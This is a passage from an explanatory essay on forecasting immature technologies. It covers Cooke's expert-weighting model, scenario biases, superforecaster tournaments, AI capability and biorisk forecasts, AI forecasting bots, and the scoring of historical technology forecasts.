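With equal weights the forecast is (10 + 70 + 30) / 3, or about 37 prisons. With Cooke's weights it is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30, or 15. The engineer gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so the engineer's forecast gets zero weight. Even without a cut-off, its weight would have been under 1%.

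### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies that clients such as the European Commission had paid for. On the test questions, Cooke's weights produced a higher combined score than equal weights in all but one study. This comparison overstates the advantage of Cooke's weights, because they were set using the same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier tests of the model, and adds that those tests measured performance with the model's own scoring formula.

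Colson and Cooke dealt with the shared questions by cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, Cooke's method did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

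The advantage of Cooke's weights came from narrower ranges. They roughly doubled the information score, but their calibration score was lower than that of equal weights. Which weighting is better depends on the decision. A prison service working out how many nets to order would like a narrow range, but one that must be prepared for a bad year may prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

Cooke's method also does better on a simpler measure of accuracy. In an earlier analysis, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the median forecast was closer to the truth with performance weights in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting the same 62 studies, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

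Other researchers had obtained weaker results by leaving out one test question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his model, and he used a coin as an example. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the model gives only a 32% chance to the tail it has to predict. Likewise, if a head is left out, the model gives heads a 32% chance.

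That objection seems fair, but Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the test on 33 studies, and different teams' software has produced inconsistent results. The model also needs at least one good judge on the panel, and there may not be one. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in the same 33 applications were statistically accurate.

Another weakness of the calibration score is that it treats the test questions as independent. If all ten concern the same prisons in the same year, one wrong assumption could spoil every answer. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

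### Test questions for a technology nobody has used

Scientists used Cooke's model throughout the long volcanic eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the model as a key aid to decisions there. A volcano that stays active for years keeps producing measurements, which organisers can turn into test questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied the model to Britain's departure from the European Union. Britain had never left before, but food prices have a long history, so the organisers could still test their experts on related questions.

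For an immature technology, the test questions have to come from a neighbouring subject. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that even in established fields researchers rarely observe the answers to the target questions, so their cross-validation shows only that skill carries over from one test question to another. Nobody has shown that skill in answering questions about hand-flown drones carries over to questions about drones that fly themselves.

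Hemming and colleagues distinguish three abilities that a good expert needs: knowing the subject, adapting that knowledge to new circumstances, and expressing it in numbers. Test questions about hand-flown drones would measure the first and third. Forecasts about self-flying drones depend heavily on the second, which those questions may not measure at all.

The engineer in the example may know little about prisons but be the only one of the three who understands how cheap self-flying drones will soon be. In that case, Cooke's weighting discards the best-informed forecast. But someone whose ranges miss six times out of ten on familiar questions is probably overconfident about unfamiliar ones too. Both readings are reasonable, and the test scores aren't enough to determine which is right.

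Research using language models as the experts points to the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that one overall weight per model works well when the model's quality is fairly stable across subjects. The main benefit of Cooke's method came from setting weights separately for each subject, which requires test questions in each one.

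Publishing the equal-weight forecast next to the weighted one seems sensible for immature technologies. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that equal weights at least avoid the uncertainty of assigning weights. The choice of test questions hardly matters if the two forecasts are close, but if they are as far apart as 15 and 37, the client should know that the answer depends on whether the governor's skill carries over.

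### How scenarios raise probabilities

Experts usually need a written scenario to judge a technology that nobody has used, and the scenario can change the probabilities they give.

*Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a 1982 experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

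That cannot be right, because every future containing both events also contains the suspension. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. But the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so the longer story felt more likely, which is known as the conjunction effect. It is a particular danger with written scenarios, because a good writer supplies a cause for every step. If a story needs five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only a 33% chance.

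How organisers word the question affects the answers. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants made the mistake much less often when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted a description than when they gave a percentage.

People also tend to give an outcome a higher probability when they judge its parts separately. In *Support theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group gave natural causes a probability of 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting raised the total from 32% to 53%. More than 90% of Americans die of natural causes, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

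People make the opposite mistake when a list leaves something out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in *Fault trees* (1978), gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some lists omitted several major causes. People given those lists should have moved the probability of the missing causes into "all other problems", raising that category from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. A panel given a list of dangers from a new technology will probably assign too little probability to dangers the list omits.

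In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing scenarios on specialists. In one exercise, experts judged whether Canada would hold together or break up, then worked through several stories leading to each outcome and judged again. Each story made its outcome seem more likely, and some experts ended up giving the mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that summed to more than 1. Tetlock found this most often among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and readily see several sides of a question, although foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research.

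Organisers can divide every probability by the total so that they sum to 100%, but this doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives a harmful outcome 50% and no harm 50%. After reading three stories of harm, the expert gives each story 30% and still gives no harm 50%, for a total of 140%. Dividing by the total puts harm at 64%, so merely reading the stories has raised the expert's estimate of harm by 14 percentage points.

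### How scenarios widen ranges

Scenarios can also correct people's tendency to estimate uncertain quantities too narrowly. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, reported experiments in *Multiple scenario development* (1993) in which people gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, in *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting* (1996), found that people who had read conflicting scenarios gave wider ranges.

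Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow. They often are, to judge by the experts in Cooke's studies.

These results fit with Tetlock's. A vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely. If a person's range leaves out extreme outcomes, a story about one widens the range and may make it more accurate. But when people divide 100% among a few outcomes, the same story can lead them to assign too much probability to the outcome it describes. Schoemaker argued that scenario planners use one bias to counteract another.

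Scenarios are therefore safer for exploring the range of what might happen than for judging how likely any one outcome is. An organiser who wants to do both could collect probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios, and include one scenario in which little happens. If the probabilities rise sharply after the reading, the organiser should ask each expert whether the scenario contained a fact they had overlooked or was simply well written.

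### Twelve military technologies

The Hamburg study *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) is an example of expert elicitation when no past answers exist. In autumn 2021, Favaro, Renic and Kühn asked 30 experts about 12 military technologies, including hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons and AI for cyber operations. The experts rated each technology's readiness in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040, on a nine-step scale from basic principles to a system proven in operation. They also scored, from 0 to 5, how far each technology could help or harm the stability of nuclear relations and respect for the laws of war.

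The experts expected about half of the 12 technologies to be ready for military use by 2030 and all of them by 2040. They expected the overall effect to be negative, and thought anti-satellite weapons and AI for information warfare looked especially bad for stability in a crisis.

None of the dated forecasts has come due yet, but there is early evidence on one of them. The experts expected hypersonic weapons to mature quickly by 2030, and within months of the survey Russian forces claimed to have used such missiles in Ukraine. The claim fits the forecast, but the Russian military had an interest in making it.

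For almost all the technologies, the experts disagreed more about 2021 than about the future. On AI for cyber operations, their ratings for 2030 and 2040 were identical. People normally know more about the present than about a date 20 years away, so their closer agreement about the future is suspicious. Part of the reason may be that the scale stops at nine, leaving optimists no room to differ. Favaro and colleagues also suggest that choosing 2040 as the end date may have led the experts to expect everything to be finished by then.

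The panel was also narrow. All 30 experts were based in Western Europe or North America, although two of the three countries they judged were Russia and China. The questions leaned towards harm. Thirty-two came in pairs, with one asking about a benefit and the other about the corresponding harm. Seven more were unpaired, including one on whether a technology could enable a disarming first strike and one on whether it could injure soldiers inhumanely.

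Nobody will be able to check the impact scores, even in 2040, because a score of 4 out of 5 for harm to crisis stability isn't a prediction of a specific event. The researchers could instead have asked for the probability that one country will destroy another's satellite by the end of 2040, which could be scored once the outcome was known.

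## Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask only questions that events will settle. Unlike the Hamburg panel's impact scores, the answers can be checked, which lets organisers find out who forecasts well. But the answers that can be checked soonest are about the next few months, when an immature technology will have had little time to do harm.

### Finding the superforecasters

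From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of tournaments on world affairs. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities and combined them however they thought best. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

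The questions were narrow, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when 199 questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Superforecasters therefore earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months, and on none that reached much beyond a year.

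About 2,250 people started the first year. All had a degree and had taken about two hours of tests. The 743 forecasters whom Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the participants were not a cross-section of the public.

At the end of that year, the researchers picked the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental groups. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters, and they spent the second year working in five teams of 12.

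With so many entrants, some people would reach the top by luck. Lucky forecasters should slip back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not slip back in either of two consecutive years.

### What made the forecasts more accurate

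The project's researchers randomly assigned forecasters in the tournament to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
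|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Most questions were yes-or-no, and always saying 50% on those would score 0.25. Untrained people working alone did only a little better than that in a question's first week. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as people working alone were in the last.

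The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the first year, another group learned to build scenarios and decision trees instead, which also helped, but less. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across all four years. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the foreign-policy think tank fp21, reports that untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and trained ones 41%, a modest gain for so little training.

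Teams helped more than training. Members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. They did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than people in teams, so discussion seems to have helped beyond the benefit of seeing other people's forecasts.

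Selecting the top performers was associated with the largest gap in accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much of that gap was due to selection. The researchers put all 60 top performers into elite teams, so there was no equally good group working alone for comparison. The superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating can't easily explain their lead in the first week, but a single opinion from a hired superforecaster lacks both the teamwork and the updating that were part of the tournament.

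The project also had to turn hundreds of forecasts into one. Its best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and then pushed the result away from 50%. That last step makes sense if people hold different pieces of evidence. If ten forecasters each have a different reason for saying 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be surer than that. One common way to make the adjustment is:

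Adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the group's average forecast, and a is a number above 1 that the analysts choose by testing values on past questions. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. If all ten forecasters have read the same newspaper article, the adjustment just makes the group's forecast overconfident.

In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues credit the combination of training, teamwork, selection and these formulas for the project's win over the simple average of the crowd. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

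One of the project's failures was a question, asked in September 2011, about whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. The answer became yes on 11 December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

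One bad score does not discredit the approach. But the forecasters arrived at 20% by counting earlier clashes, and someone forecasting the first deaths from a technology that has never been used has no earlier cases to count.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also been collecting much longer-range forecasts since the 1980s. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored probability forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

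Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they were no better at predicting border changes. Forecasts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, and accuracy fell faster for borders, where expertise had not helped with shorter forecasts either. So long-range forecasting skill exists on at least one subject, and whether specialists outperform generalists over five years may help indicate whether they will over 25.

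The researchers chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of success. Few countries build a nuclear weapon or lose a province in any decade, so predicting no change is usually a good guess. By 1988, nuclear weapons had also existed for more than 40 years, and experts knew which governments had tried to get them and why some had stopped. Forecasters of an immature technology usually have to predict something that changes quickly and has no such history.

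### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of forecasting on immature technology. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, opened it in June 2022. Over five months, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines as late as 2100.

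Participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters discussed their answers with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged teams from the two groups so that they could debate their forecasts. Because participants could not be paid within a reasonable time for accurate forecasts about 2100, the organisers also rewarded them for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' answers.

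By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
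| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, both near the worst possible score of 1. The experts' probability was nearly four times the superforecasters', but the scores are close because both groups thought the event very unlikely.

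All four results depended on how fast AI models improved, so anyone who expected slow progress in 2022 was likely to miss all four. It would be unfair to count these misses as four independent failures.

The experts' better forecasts on AI don't show that they understand technology better in general, because they were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Both groups expected too much progress there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and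 carbon capture.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two rules that require no expertise, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule is right about disasters until one occurs, so its success here is a poor reason to use it for planning.

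The median of the participants' forecasts was again more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats five-sixths of the field. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend.

Most people quote the long-range forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and of a lesser catastrophe at 20%, while the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

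The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on each long-run risk, so short-run accuracy does little to help choose between the two groups. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

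Dropout and question wording are also reasons to treat the long-range numbers with care. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may be unusually interested in extinction risks. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave probabilities about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and probably less easily swayed by wording, but the institute had not tested that.

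*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a cost-benefit study, uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for the danger of engineered pandemics, on the grounds that they are probably the best estimates in existence. That may well be true, but the study appeared well before the institute scored the first batch of questions, and those scores don't show who is right about pandemics in 2100.

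### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

The tournament did not explain why well-informed people disagreed so much about AI. In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading and debating in spring 2023.

The two groups hardly differed on what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried group put it at 20%. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

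Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, so better forecasts of capability would leave most of this disagreement about harm unresolved.

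Forecasts of capability do at least resolve, and many have turned out too cautious. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of unsolved problems in mathematics. If AI does so, the 60% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.16 whether the solution comes in 2026 or in 2039, so the score on a question with a single distant deadline can fail to show how early an event came.

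The panel's shorter-term forecasts show the timing better. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which was already most of the increase the median expert had predicted for the year.

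People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many expecting very rapid progress. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for a test of AI research tasks (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and a test of very hard mathematics (40% against 40.7%). They overestimated the score on a coding test and underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. These forecasts covered only about a year, while the Olympiad question had been open for three, so the comparison doesn't prove that enthusiasts forecast better than superforecasters.

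The same people did worse on questions about the wider world than on questions about test scores. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. That rating describes what a model could help somebody do, rather than how much harm has occurred.

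Biology provides the clearest case of a capability arriving earlier than forecast. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts' median rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses problems from laboratory work.

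Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, while o3 scored 43.8% overall.

A later study gives some reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists about a similar outbreak in 2028, after models had passed the virology test. The median was again 0.3%, although this time the definition also covered outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The panels were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, forecasters may expect a capability to alarm them more than it does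 once it arrives, or the second panel may have given little weight to a written test.

Parry and colleagues also had the 77 people predict the results of the randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with or without language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with models to finish the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices without models, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Superforecasters were the most accurate group, predicting 16% with models and 8% without, and virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%. The groups were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

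Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test but overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Forecasters who corrected for the first error by assuming that everything about AI comes sooner than expected would have made the second one worse. A virologist may know exactly which step of a protocol a model can explain and still misjudge how often a beginner will make handling mistakes, such as dropping the sample.

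When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a 2028 outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, with 25% of novices succeeding instead of 5%. A government can use these answers to plan for which laboratory results should worry it, though it can't tell from them whether 0.7% is accurate.

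Very few forecasts of harm have resolved. None of the settled AI questions in these studies counted people hurt or money stolen with AI. The closest was the laboratory trial, which measured skill at harmless versions of the work. The 2022 tournament did settle some questions about nuclear and biological weapons, but where the feared event did not happen, low forecasts all scored almost the same. The 2028 outbreak forecasts will probably end the same way, since forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% would both get Brier scores below 0.001 if the event does not happen.

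### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments, and they have improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

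In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20 points. Metaculus bases the score on the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities, so a 20-point lead is roughly equivalent to the professionals giving the true outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%. By spring 2026, the lead had fallen to 1.25 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round.

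Selecting the best forecasters mattered for bots, as it had for people, since adding more forecasters helps little when most of them are weak. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the best ten almost matched them.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its own benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it was comparing current AI with an extrapolation from those scores. *The Copier Line* points out that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and that forecasters can see the market price. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than that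 price and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore look superhuman mostly by copying the market and avoiding mistakes.

Good Judgment also disputes parity in *Not So Fast*, reporting that AI has not equalled its superforecasters in the company's work for clients. The company sells superforecasts and admits that its sample is small. It also says that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin", which the two 2026 rounds no longer support. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that in 2025 he thought AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought it was close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he also has an interest in the answer, but the Metaculus figures support his later view.

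AI forecasters could be useful for immature technologies because they are cheap enough to run on thousands of small questions, with updates every day. A government worried about engineered pandemics could follow forecasts of laboratory results, sales of DNA equipment and new safety rules, whereas a human panel might manage only a few questions a year. But nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters do well over long periods. The questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) all resolved between January and May. Typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Success on such questions gives little reason to trust a bot's forecast of 2040, just as success in the IARPA tournaments gave little reason to trust a superforecaster's.

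## Old technology forecasts scored against what happened

People have published long-range technology forecasts for more than a century, and many can now be scored because their deadlines have passed. Researchers who graded these forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 89%. The rates vary partly because the forecasts covered different subjects and looked different distances ahead, but much of the variation comes from how the researchers graded them.

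### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experienced technologists grade the list independently. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 simply wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as correct.

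That was a fairly strict rule. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it failed.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts to people's homes among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

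Kahn and Wiener also roughly stated their confidence, which is rare in old forecasts. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He also cites their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range corresponds to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so the first hundred innovations should have had probabilities above 83%.

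If Kahn and Wiener had given all 100 forecasts a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one a 50% chance. But they wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so whether they were overconfident depends on how seriously one takes that disclaimer.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar success rate in an older collection of American predictions, fewer than half of which had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own subjects than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, whereas predicting no change was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament.

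### Forecasts with a year attached

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts to see which affected accuracy. Only two did. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they looked less far ahead.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, count a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule allowed them a wider window, such as 12 years for an event predicted 20 years ahead.

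A forecast also counted as a failure if the event came too early. That is reasonable for a company timing a product launch, but a prison service that had prepared for self-flying drones to arrive by 2030 would much rather see them in 2035 than in 2026.

Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Each scientist graded only the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, and gave partial credit to those that were partly true.

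A forecast counted as entirely true if the system existed anywhere in the world as a tested and qualified prototype, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber operations and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

The gap resembles the one Albright found. He explained it by arguing that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious. If Albright is right, the high scores are less encouraging for someone forecasting a technology with no trend yet.

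### Delphi studies decades later

Few people have checked a Delphi study's forecasts after their deadline. Kott and Perconti describe one such check, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, of a 1981 study of mental health care. The panel predicted that nine developments would occur within 30 years and that nine others would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. Coin tosses would do that well about one time in 20, so the panel probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to say how much.

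William Halal reported even better results for his own forecasting project, TechCast, which predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. But experts seem to have judged whether a technology had reached 30%, and they could have been generous.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the most famous Delphi forecast at RAND in 1964. Its panels made forecasts decades ahead on subjects such as automation, space travel and scientific breakthroughs. It has no comparable success rate, and its wording makes one hard to produce. Muehlhauser gives several examples of vague forecasts from 1964 that appear to come from this study. One was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was that a central data store "with wide access"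 would exist between 1971 and 1991. The panel may have been right if wide access means thousands of users, but it was decades too early if it means billions.

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Anyone grading the RAND panel's forecasts today would have to supply the missing definitions, and the score would partly depend on which ones they chose.

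### Experts against trend lines

Cost forecasts are much easier to check. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with those from two simple models, then checked both against actual costs in 2019.

One model was Moore's law, in the general sense that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

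Cost = C₀ × (x / x₀)⁻ᵇ

Here C₀ is the cost when total production was x₀, x is total production now, and b measures how quickly the cost has fallen as total production grew. If every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings reduce it to about 51% of its starting level.

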